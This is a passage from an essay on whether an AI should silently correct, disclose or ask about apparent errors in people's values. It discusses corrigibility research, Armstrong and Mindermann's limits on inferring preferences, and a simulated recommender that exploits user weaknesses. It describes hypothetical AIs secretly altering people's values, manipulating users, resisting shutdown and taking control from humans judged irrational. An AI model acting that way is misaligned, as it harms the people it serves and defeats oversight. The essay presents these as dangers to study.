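If Maria instead says "Fix whatever you find and never tell me," it's hard to say what she has agreed to, because she can't know whether the AI will change her working hours or her religion. She also can't tell when the permission has become outdated. She could let someone she trusts see what the AI has done and withdraw the permission for her, though that person may not know her well enough to spot every mistake.

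Permission doesn't make the AI more accurate either. In the first row of the worked example, silent correction still scores −1 if the person has agreed to it. The agreement removes the objection that the AI had no right to act, but the AI would still do better by asking.

No such permission should cover acting on a conclusion that someone's values favour their death. The conclusion is likely to be an error produced by extrapolating those values, and nobody could reverse the result. If the harm from a wrong correction were 1,000,000 in the example instead of 100, silent correction would be better than leaving the matter alone only if *p* were above 0.99999, and it's hard to see how an AI could justify that much confidence about anyone's values.

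### One person answering for everyone

An AI that acts on the extrapolated volition of all humanity can't easily explain the result to billions of people and wait for each to agree. Instead, Yudkowsky's Last Judge, a single person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would approve or reject the result on everyone's behalf.

The judge's answer is so limited because the judge has no special right to decide humanity's future. Yudkowsky puts the rule as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Maria should be able to change any detail of the AI's plan for her own life, but a judge who could change the details of everyone else's future would be taking over the world.

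Even a judge who can only approve or reject outcomes could steer the result by rejecting them until one they liked appeared. Yudkowsky would therefore allow about three attempts at designing the extrapolation. Choosing among three options gives the designers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), while choosing among sixteen would give them 4. Arbital adds that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

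Whoever judges the outcome must distinguish a fault in the extrapolation from an improvement that looks horrifying, and a mistake in either direction could be disastrous. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks who looked at a good future would be tempted to veto it, but if they refused to look, a faulty AI might turn their world into paperclips. The more carefully people check the outcome, the more chances they have to veto it simply because they dislike it.

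A broad-minded judge could probably recognise the paperclips. But Yudkowsky also describes a much harder case, in which humanity's extrapolated volition is for infants to develop in their own way instead of growing into ordinary humans. The judge sees weeping parents, reads wise philosophical arguments for the policy, and must decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote down ten questions of this kind, he wouldn't get ten right answers.

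Arbital suggests a different check, in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors votes on the outcome for humanity. The vote is only on whether that outcome is too horrible to allow, regardless of whether the contributors might get something better by rejecting it. If the vote is no, the AI extrapolates humanity's wishes again, leaving out the parts of people that would seize power with no concern for others. If the second outcome is also rejected, the AI shuts down.

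Extrapolated voters should be less likely than a living judge to recoil from moral progress and veto it. But they come from the same method they're supposed to check, so a fault in the method could affect their votes too. A living judge is more likely to notice that the method has gone wrong.

People could also consent in advance. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree on how an AI should weigh the evidence. It notes that they can agree more easily before the AI has an answer, or if the AI doesn't tell them the answer. In the second case, a whole population would be agreeing not to be told, and as with Maria's blanket permission, nobody would notice if the method were faulty. A better agreement would let the judge see the answer but settle beforehand what counts as a fault, much as Jessica described the signs of her mania while she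 was well.

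## The case for leaving people's values alone

The AI has already found an error in Maria's values by the time it corrects them silently, tells her about the error or asks her first. Someone might object that an AI shouldn't look for flaws in people's values or change them. On this view, it should help people get what they want, which includes telling Fred where the diamond is.

Three arguments support leaving people's values alone. One is that people have the authority to set their own ends. Another is that the corrected values an AI would be looking for often don't exist. The last is that an AI that acts on its own view of what is good is dangerous, even if its view is mostly right. You can accept any one of these without the others, and they support slightly different rules.

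### Who sets a person's ends

If an accountant tells Maria that the family business is losing money, she can check the figures and decide what to do. But if an AI tells her that her devotion to the business is only guilt, it is questioning one of the values she uses to make such decisions. People who take her authority over her own values seriously will say that the AI shouldn't do this unless she asks it to.

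London and Heidari think of people as forming, pursuing and revising their own life plans. They also object to measuring everything in a life on a single scale, because doing so assumes that it's always acceptable to trade one part of a life for another. An AI that calls Maria's Saturdays at the shop a mistake probably relies on such a scale, since it has to decide how many free weekends her grandfather's name above the door is worth, even though she may never have accepted that one can be traded for the other.

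A stronger claim is that an unrequested diagnosis is already an intrusion, even if the AI leaves every decision to her. To reach the diagnosis, the AI had to treat messages she wrote for other reasons as evidence about her motives. Once she hears it, she can't forget it at will, and she may wonder about guilt every time she unlocks the shop. Even if the AI first asks whether she wants to hear it, she learns from the question that the AI has been analysing her and has found something.

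Friends often diagnose each other's problems without permission, and people are often grateful. But a friend has usually earned the right to do this over some years, and Maria can point out the friend's problems in return. The argument seems to show that an AI should get general permission before it looks for flaws. It doesn't show that the AI should keep quiet if Maria asks why she is always tired and guilt looks like part of the answer, because she has raised the question herself.

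Respecting people's plans doesn't require an AI to help with every goal they have. London and Heidari criticise a model of assistance in which a robot helps a human reach whatever goal the human sets, because it would count help with trivial goals as assistance even when those goals have little to do with the person's well-being.

### The rational chooser inside

Economists have had a similar dispute. They traditionally measured people's welfare by how well their preferences were satisfied, which assumes that preferences don't depend on irrelevant details of how choices are presented. Experiments showed that they often do. Many behavioural economists then treated the inconsistent choices as mistakes and tried to work out what people would have chosen if they hadn't made those mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this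 approach "preference purification" and argue that it assumes each person has a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology.

The argument begins with experiments like one in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Students who had been given the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. It's hard to see what could justify such a large difference, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another study, workers chose a free snack for the following week, and they were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Again, this doesn't show whether the healthy choice or the unhealthy one was the mistake.

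A purifier would ask what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this with Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has all these powers but is otherwise like Joe. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts and his values settle which is better, he will work it out. If they don't, he still feels Joe's inclination towards whichever is displayed more prominently, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by following it.

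If we insist that a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up for Joe, and there is no reason to think Joe had that preference all along.

It doesn't help either to identify the inner chooser with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues point out that reflective thinking evolved later, apparently to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. There's no obvious reason why it should have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

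### Errors that belong to the model

Infante and colleagues also criticise a statistical form of purification. This criticism, which concerns two choices known as the Allais paradox, applies directly to AI.

| | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Situation 2 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

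Many people take the first gamble in situation 1 and the second gamble in situation 2. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow this. It gives each outcome a utility *u* and ranks gambles by their average utility. The choice in situation 1 then implies that

0.11 × *u*($500,000) > 0.10 × *u*($2,500,000) + 0.01 × *u*($0)

and the choice in situation 2 implies the opposite.

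People seem to treat the step from 99% to 100% as bigger than the step from 10% to 11%. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a way to correct choices affected by this bias. For example, a doctor may have to decide for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The doctor can use the answers to estimate how unevenly the patient weighs probabilities, replace those weights with the true probabilities, and choose the treatment that ranks highest under the corrected preferences.

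Infante and colleagues question whether the patient has made a mistake at all. People who make these choices have just read the exact probabilities and could repeat them if asked, so they don't hold the false beliefs that their choices seem to imply. An AI that learns values could easily see errors in the same way. If it fits a model of a rational chooser to Maria's behaviour, whatever the model fails to fit will look like her errors, and formal work on inferring preferences suggests that her choices alone can't show otherwise.

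The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop expected utility theory, at first made the choices in the Allais paradox that violate it. He then redescribed the gambles as lottery tickets, decided that one of his choices was a mistake, and reversed it. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that it was the only correct way to resolve the inconsistency. Before Savage reflected, there may have been no fact about which choice was the error, so an AI that corrected him in advance might have been deciding for him.

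Infante and colleagues' critique still counts many ordinary errors as errors. They accept that consumers make a mistake when they buy identical energy from a more expensive supplier, because the prices provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. Fred's guess about the diamond is the same kind of error. The green-shoes campaigner is a harder case, but the conflict is with the campaigner's own wish to act from good motives, not with an economist's axiom.

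### Correcting preferences without an inner chooser

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, replied that it doesn't need an inner rational chooser. *The Econ within or the Econ above* describes his example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her, and regrets each one as soon as it is over. We don't have to believe in a second, wiser woman inside her to say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational.

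*The Econ within or the Econ above* turns this reply into a definition, on which a person's purified preferences are the ones they would have if their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together rationally and they otherwise changed as little as possible. Purifying preferences is then more a matter of making the person's existing attitudes consistent than of uncovering hidden preferences.

This is probably the best reply available. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise, though Sugden still defends the charge against behavioural economics in general. The definition works well for the woman with the sugar binges, because nearly everything else she thinks and wants favours the fruit. It works less well for the workers' snacks, because an imaginary worker who always picks the apple may be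 just as close to the real one as an imaginary worker who always picks the Mars bar. *The Econ within or the Econ above* recognises this problem and suggests treating purified preferences as fallible evidence of what is good for someone.

Good evidence alone doesn't justify acting on it behind the person's back. *The Econ within or the Econ above* considers someone who would be better off eating an apple but would swap it for chocolate, and recommends persuading them with reasons instead of just handing them the apple. Hausman also has reservations about policies that exploit people's psychological weaknesses to benefit them. So someone can accept purification as a way to find out what is good for people and still reject silent correction.

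Bernheim and Rangel's approach can also work without an inner chooser. They ignore choices people made when they couldn't properly attend to or process the information, then rely only on preferences that stay the same however the choice is presented. Suppose one person's valuations matched both medians in the mug experiment. However the choice was presented, they would take $8 over the mug and the mug over $2. At $5 their choice would depend on the presentation, so the method doesn't rank the mug against the money. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms of the field.

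An AI could adopt this rule and say nothing about errors at $5, but it may still have to act. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein point out that a cafeteria has to put some food at the front. They conclude that its director can't avoid influencing people and should do so for their good. An AI that plans Maria's week is in the same position, because any plan makes some choices easier than others.

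Infante and colleagues suggest what they call *regularisation* for such cases. A doctor or planner can use a consistent version of someone's preferences because a decision method needs one, without claiming that it is what the person really wants. An AI that does this can honestly tell someone, "You gave me two prices for the mug, so I used the lower one," because that describes the AI's own choice. It may have no evidence for saying "You overvalue things you own," which attributes a defect to the person.

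### An AI with no view of the good

AI researchers have a different reason to keep an AI's judgement away from people's values, because they worry about losing control of the AI. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as requiring an AI to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Designers have usually wanted to combine corrigibility with another goal, such as curing cancer, but an AI with that goal has a reason to resist being switched off before achieving it.

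Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make corrigibility an AI's only goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI whose overriding aim is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, Harms argued for giving the AI no moral values at all. It would obey carefully, keep its side effects small, and report anything that might be going wrong. He expects any grander goal, even one we agree with, to become distorted as a powerful AI improves itself. If an AI with a distorted goal corrected people's values to match, it would pass the distortion on to them.

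Harms illustrates the idea with an imaginary assistant whose owner gets drunk every Friday. The assistant could ignore this, or it could openly suggest that he stop, and offer him a drug that would remove the desire, or it could give him the drug without asking. It thinks he would probably be glad afterwards if it drugged him, but it makes the open suggestion instead. He refuses and tells it to be even more reluctant to change his values.

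This rules out silent correction but allows the assistant to comment on its owner's habits. The assistant raises his drinking because he is worse at correcting it when drunk. A corrigible AI may therefore look for flaws in people if those flaws weaken their control over it. Someone who considers an unrequested diagnosis an intrusion should find this assistant rather intrusive.

The main objection is that such an AI would help people carry out their own mistakes. If Maria decided to sell the business out of spite towards her brother, the AI would check that she understood the consequences and then sell it. A corrigible AI built for slave owners in 1800 would have helped them run their plantations. Harms acknowledges this, describing these systems as amoral and his own proposal as "extremely dangerous", and he would rather slow down AI development. But he argues that if a corrigible AI helps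 people do something foolish, they can still notice and tell it to stop, whereas an AI that is confidently wrong about what is good may not let them. That advantage is much smaller when the foolish thing is irreversible.

Corrigibility also protects only the people the AI answers to. If Maria is a customer and the AI answers to the company that runs it, the company could order it to make her spend more time using the product. A perfectly corrigible AI would obey, so it could change her values to serve the company's interests even though it wouldn't change them based on its own opinions.

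Harms says that no AI company is pursuing the proposal and that essentially no experiments have followed his theoretical work. He has also abandoned his mathematical definition of corrigibility after finding that it would reward an AI for ruining the world.

### Leaving a wish alone and preventing a death

An AI that leaves people's values alone can still act when someone wants to die, because preventing a death is different from changing a wish. A climber's friends may have stopped trying to talk her out of dangerous routes, but they will still call mountain rescue if she gets stuck. Similarly, an AI can help a suicidal person reach emergency services or someone they trust without telling them that their wish is an error or trying to argue them out of it.

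The comparison is imperfect because the climber wants her friends to call, while the suicidal person may not. Preventing the death may then override what the suicidal person wants without changing that desire, so people who defend leaving values alone have to decide whether to allow such an intervention.

Those who defend people's authority over their own values can allow intervention during a crisis if they are soft paternalists. London and Heidari also give people a right to a basic minimum in each area of life, because without it they can't pursue any plans, and it would be strange if that minimum didn't include help to survive a crisis. A stricter defender of authority would respect a settled and informed decision, such as a dying patient's refusal of treatment, even when that means not preventing a death. But an AI talking to someone in crisis usually can't know whether their decision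 is settled.

The critique of purification doesn't require leaving a suicidal person unprotected either. Infante and colleagues explicitly set aside whether governments should act paternalistically. Their argument does undermine one popular justification for intervening, that the calm person is the real one and the suicidal person is a distortion. It also rules out treating the wish to die as what the person really wanted all along. If someone's wishes change from week to week and neither version is the real one, there is still a strong reason to keep them safe, because they have to be alive to go on choosing.

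Harms's imaginary assistant removes a rusty nail from a wall because the nail could make its owner seriously ill or kill him, and then he couldn't correct the assistant. By the same reasoning, it would help him if he were in danger. This is a cold reason to save someone, and it may not be reliable. If he ordered the assistant not to call anyone, obeying him would conflict with keeping him able to correct it, and it isn't clear which the assistant would choose.

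A request for help with dying would be a harder test. An AI that leaves values alone can always refuse, since refusing doesn't change what the person wants. But an AI with no view of what is good has no moral reason to refuse. Its operators would have to order it never to assist and to bring in human help, and make sure that a person in crisis couldn't cancel that order.

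## Can an AI tell an error from a value?

Suppose Tom used to play in a band, cook for his friends and go walking on Sundays. Over six months he gives up all three and starts spending his evenings alone. An AI that has managed his calendar for years could explain this in two ways. Tom may still want music and friends in his life, but depression makes everything seem like a lot of effort for no pleasure. Or he may have stopped caring about these things. If depression is the cause, the AI has found an error that Tom would probably like help with. But if he no longer cares about the band, an AI that keeps steering him back to it is working against him.

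People who want an AI to correct errors, report them or ask about them all assume it can find them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) cast doubt on that in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their result implies that the AI can't tell which explanation is right from Tom's behaviour alone, however long it watches him.

### One behaviour, many explanations

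Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward *R* is a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns those values into conduct, and it includes all the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. Together they produce the policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

The AI observes π and has to infer *R*. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π perfectly and could predict everything Tom will ever do. It still can't infer *R*, because for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward. The AI is like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and has to say what the first one is. More observations can only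 make it more certain of π, which doesn't determine *R*.

Three extreme explanations fit any behaviour at all. Suppose Tom could go out tonight and stays in.

| Explanation | Reward for staying in | Reward for going out | How Tom chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | He takes the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | He takes the action with the lowest reward |
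| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | He stays in whatever the rewards are |

In the first row, Tom wants exactly what he does and never makes a mistake. In the second, he hates everything he does and always gets it wrong, and in the third, he wants nothing.

Nobody would believe any of these about Tom, but the two plausible explanations have the same structure. One combines his old reward with a distorted planner, and the other a new reward with a sound planner. An AI that reasons with probabilities updates its confidence according to how well each explanation predicts what it sees. If both predict Tom's evenings equally well, an AI that begins 70% confident that Tom is depressed will still be 70% confident after a thousand evenings.

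Even when two explanations of someone's behavior seem to make different predictions, we may still need our existing beliefs to choose between them. If Tom gets treatment for depression and picks up his guitar again, the natural conclusion is that he wanted to play all along. But someone could also say that the treatment gave him a new desire to play. Most of us would reject this second explanation because of what we already believe about depression and about people.

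An AI that guesses could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about *regret*, which is how much worse an outcome is than the best one available. It implies that, whatever an AI does, at least one reward that fits the person's behaviour would give it at least half the maximum possible regret.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an AI can't choose between explanations of a person's behaviour this way. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any explanation that fits Tom must contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each explanation in the table is a description of what Tom does plus a few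 lines of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

We can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite either. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct explanation of Tom, whatever it is, and have the planner reverse each one back before using it, the two changes cancel out. The predicted behavior is the same, and the program is barely longer.

The correct explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe Tom's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include the size of every effect like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the correct explanation is more complex, and they call this claim a conjecture.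 Their proofs also require a reasonable programming language, since you could invent one in which the correct explanation is the shortest program, though you would have to know that explanation first.

### The assumptions that decide Tom's case

People judge each other's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. We don't get these from observation alone, and many are so obvious that nobody states them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is bad.

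Several assumptions could settle Tom's case, and they don't all settle it the same way.

| Assumption | What it implies about Tom | Who might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| What someone enjoyed for years is a better guide to their values than the last six months | He is probably making an error | The AI's designers |
| Losing interest in almost everything at once is more often a symptom than a change of mind | He is probably making an error | Doctors |
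| An adult's current choices show what they value | His values have changed | Economists who infer preferences from choices |
| What Tom says he misses, when he thinks about it, is good evidence of what he values | It depends on his answer | Tom |

Designers will supply some of these assumptions without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong point out that programmers may build them in while labelling data or correcting what look like obvious errors. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand, so they expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the AI does, and refine them. A language model presumably also picks up many assumptions from the human writing it learns from.

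People disagree about the assumptions needed to tell an error from a value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite an experiment on the Allais paradox, in which many people make a pair of choices that is inconsistent with expected utility theory. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So when an AI calls Tom's withdrawal an error, that judgment depends partly on whose assumptions it uses.

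Asking Tom doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour, and the theorem covers it. "I miss my friends" could come from a man who misses his friends, or from a man who doesn't and says the opposite of what he feels. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values, and if Tom is depressed, his answer may be distorted. To learn anything from his answer, the AI must assume that people's considered statements are evidence of what they value. Still, nearly everyone would want others to make this assumption about them, and it lets Tom influence the result.

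The AI might also try to tell errors from values by looking at how the person's brain reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob, who is acting very confidently, and she calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants money, and calls because the odds favour her cards. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and calls because his confidence convinces her that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, you could read her code to see whether she was relying on her cards or on Bob's manner. But you would still have to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" actually represented her chance of winning, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled at all.

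In narrower cases, a few assumptions can be enough. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) deals with people who make a series of yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, as a doctor might when deciding whom to treat. Their preferences are how bad they think one type of mistake is compared with the other. An observer can identify this trade-off exactly, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. This is easier when the decisions are more uncertain, because in a clear case people with very different preferences will decide the same way. However, the method assumes that the person is weighing two particular mistakes against each other, and the AI doesn't know that much about what Tom is trying to do.

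### Teaching an AI about known biases

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to describe a bias mathematically and let the AI look for it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes they could quit. An AI that treats people's choices as roughly optimal would conclude that this person likes smoking, so it would predict their behaviour well but misunderstand what they value.

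Evans and colleagues built a model that includes false beliefs and temptation as well as preferences. To represent temptation, they used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away might count for 1/(1 + *d*) of its value. Someone who discounts like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money feels like $55. But they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, because those amounts feel like $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

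The model was given three trips by an imaginary person choosing where to eat. The person went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, and took a long detour to the café that avoided passing the donut shop. An ordinary model would infer that the person prefers donuts. This one assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, since someone who goes out of their way to avoid temptation probably doesn't want to give in to it. Evans and colleagues then showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café.

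This improves on treating every choice as an endorsement. But the human judges were close to evenly split, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. In another experiment, people saw a single trip by someone whose preferences and beliefs they didn't know. Some explained the detour by suggesting that the person had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. Both the model and the people rated false beliefs and preferences as more likely explanations than a struggle with temptation.

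The model also assumes which preferences are the real ones. It treats what the person would choose from a distance as their preference, and the pull of a nearby donut as a bias. Someone else could say that the person loves donuts and has an unrealistic picture of themselves as a café-goer. Agreement with human judges shows that the model's assumptions match ours, not that its conclusions about people are true, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard for future work. It would also be much harder to write a formula for what depression does to Tom's choices than for what delay does to $100.

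### The danger of knowing people's weaknesses

An AI that learns people's biases can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day out of a thousand and earns a point whenever the user watches to the end. Each user has five preferences, such as for certain genres, and five weaknesses, such as for cliff-hangers. The chance that the user finishes a video is

*e*^(−Δ<sub>R</sub>² − Δ<sub>p</sub>²)

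where Δ<sub>R</sub> measures how far the video is from the user's preferences, and Δ<sub>p</sub> how far its tricks are from the user's weaknesses. The user gets nothing out of the tricks. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>² to them, compared with 0 for whatever else they might have done.

Two made-up videos show how this can go wrong. The first has Δ<sub>R</sub>² = 0.05 and Δ<sub>p</sub>² = 0.7. The user has a 47% chance of finishing it, and it's worth 5 to them. The second suits them less but manipulates them better, with Δ<sub>R</sub>² = 0.15 and Δ<sub>p</sub>² = 0.1. They have a 78% chance of finishing it, and it's worth −5 to them. A system designed to get people to finish videos will recommend the second one.

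The same thing happened in the simulation, which averaged results over 150 users. A system given users' preferences and weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the video they would like best got them to finish 46%, but left them about 3 points better off. A third system started with only the users' preferences. It did the least harm of the systems that optimized for views, but did more harm as it learned users' weaknesses.

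Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it's more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, however powerful the AI is. Armstrong (2022) sums up the paper's advice in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, saying that AIs at every level of power and alignment should learn preferences rather than biases. The simulation supports a slightly weaker claim, because the systems that did harm also had the goal of maximising views. Knowing about users' weakness for cliff-hangers wouldn't have made a system recommend worse videos if its only goal had been to benefit them.

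But an AI that searches for errors in people's values will build up a list of their weaknesses whatever its goal is, and its goal may change or may never have been quite right. If Maria's AI concludes that she works out of guilt, it can use that guilt to make her work more, and so can any company that can read its notes. Keeping the finding secret from Maria makes this worse, because if she knew about it, she could at least be suspicious when the AI brings up her parents.

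An AI with good intentions poses another risk. Suppose it has worked out what Tom values and believes that his planner is faulty. It calculates that Tom will get more of what he values if it makes his choices for him. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that robots shouldn't always obey, because a robot serving people's preferences would "take control away from an irrational human". They add that their mathematics doesn't yet capture ideas like self-determination. An AI that relied on this mathematics would therefore see nothing wrong with taking over, even though its belief that Tom is irrational depends on assumptions it can't check.

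### Whether a value's origin can show that it is an error

An AI might examine where people's values came from instead of what people do. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then find out that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still happen to be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have given it to you either way.

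Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the premises that natural selection strongly shaped some of our values and that it doesn't track what is really right or good. The conclusion is that we aren't justified in holding those values. Some philosophers use these arguments against particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that our own species matters most, and others use them against morality as a whole. Dale and Saad describe the arguments as extremely controversial and consider the sweeping versions arguably the least plausible. Some critics object that the arguments would discredit many of our other beliefs too.

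Even if an argument of this kind succeeds, an AI couldn't learn from it what to correct. The pill gives you a reason to check where baobabs come from, but not to conclude that they come from somewhere else. Similarly, if evolution explains why people want revenge, they have a reason to reconsider revenge, but the explanation doesn't settle what they should decide.

It's also unclear whether the analogy works for personal values. A belief about trees can be true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, but Tom's love of playing the guitar isn't true or false. Dale and Saad discuss philosophers who think that moral facts depend on what people would accept after reflection. On that view, a value's origin can still matter, because someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might give up the belief after learning all the facts, including how the belief evolved.

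This fits the idea that an error in someone's values is one they would disown if they understood how it arose. Parents probably love their children partly because evolution favoured parents who did, and hardly any love them less on learning this. But the green-shoes campaigner would give up the campaign on learning that it came from bitterness. An AI can't tell these cases apart by studying the origins alone. It could predict how each person would react, but it would be relying on the same model of them that may already be mistaken. Or it could tell them where the value came from and see how they react.

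Dale and Saad think that AIs should err on the side of changing values too little in response to debunking arguments, because a bad response could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a good one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They imagine an AI that correctly learns to reject favouritism towards one's own species, then goes too far and rejects the importance of friends and family. Such an AI could easily explain away Maria's devotion to the family shop. Dale and Saad suggest safeguards such as training AIs to get a human overseer's approval before high-stakes actions.

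### How accurately language models infer motives

Language models still make confident guesses about people, and some of the guesses seem quite good. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes screenshots of someone's computer use over several days and tries to work out their motives. One model turns the screenshots into factual observations. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, groups observations that conflict or form a pattern, and suggests a motive behind each group. It then repeats the process with the suggested motives from different days, looking for more general ones.

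To test the results, Zhao and colleagues recorded nine people's screens for at least four days. The participants then rated the system's insights and an earlier system's more factual statements on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They gave 174 ratings in total.

| Statement the participants rated | Inferred motives | Factual statements |
|---|---|---|
| "this statement about me is accurate" | 1.30 | 1.72 |
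| "this statement reveals something important about who I am, not just what I do" | 1.17 | −0.37 |

Participants found the motives much deeper and only slightly less accurate. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but with only nine people the study could easily have missed a real one. An average of 1.30 is a little better than "somewhat agree". That would be a respectable score for a stranger who had watched someone work for a few days, but it's a weak basis for secretly changing that person's life.

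These ratings measure whether people recognised themselves, which isn't quite the same as whether the system was right. Someone may reject an accurate insight because it is unflattering, or accept a vague one that would fit almost anybody. The study compared insights only with factual statements about the same person, so we don't know how highly participants would have rated an insight about somebody else. Still, some participants felt they had learned something new. One of a further 12 people who tried the system said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion.

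In a second test, these 12 people rated actions that an AI assistant might take for them on a scale from 1 to 7. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs, while actions based only on the task scored 3.84. Both kinds scored the same for immediate usefulness. So imperfect guesses about motives can still help an assistant decide what to suggest, at least when people see the suggestions and can turn them down.

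The system detected that one participant's cooking with friends competed with his research, and treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but not that it was bad for him. The screenshots couldn't have shown that research matters more than cooking with friends, so that assumption must have come from the system. It also misjudged a woman it observed only during her spring break, and another participant found some of its insights "dramatized". Stronger models may well make fewer mistakes like these, and months of data would help prevent the spring-break error. But no amount of data about how the first participant spends his week will show whether he cooks too much. Zhao and colleagues learned that the system was wrong about him by showing him its conclusions.

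### Offering the diagnosis as a hypothesis

The less certain an AI is about an error, the more it has to gain from telling the person before it acts, partly because this avoids wrong corrections, which can do far more harm than right ones do good. More observation may resolve some of the AI's uncertainty, such as whether Tom has hurt his wrist and can't play the guitar. But it won't resolve whether to trust his past enjoyment or his present choices, so someone has to choose an assumption. Tom has a better claim to make that choice than the AI or its designers, but he needs to know about the choice to make it.

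The AI's wording also matters. "You are depressed and don't really want to be alone" presents one explanation as an established fact. The AI could instead tell Tom that he has stopped seeing the band and his friends, and that it can't tell whether he has lost interest or something is making it hard to see them. It could add that doctors take this kind of change seriously, which gives him a reason to get help. It could also ask what he thinks, because he may have a third explanation that the AI never considered, such as a falling-out with the drummer.

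The AI doesn't have to share every guess it is unsure of. It can drop a poorly supported theory about why Tom buys so many jackets, as long as it doesn't start hiding jacket adverts without telling him.

The AI should offer Tom help even before it knows which explanation is right. Talking to a friend or a doctor would do him little harm if his interests have changed, and could help him a great deal if he is ill. If he seems to be in danger, the AI should immediately help him reach someone who can support him.

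## Does being told do harm?

An AI that offers Tom its suspicion as a hypothesis is still giving him bad news. He might brood over it, or start to think of himself as ill and give up on the band for good. The fear of doing harm is greater when someone may be suicidal, because raising the subject might cause the death it was meant to prevent. This fear is the strongest reason for an AI to keep quiet. Medicine's therapeutic exception rests on the same fear, but it covers only serious harm, so we need to know how often bad news causes harm that serious.

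The closest evidence comes from studies of people who answered questions about suicide or learned something frightening about their health. It is hard to interpret because a serious illness can make people miserable whether or not anyone tells them about it, and many of the studies include only people who chose to find out.

### Asking about suicidal thoughts

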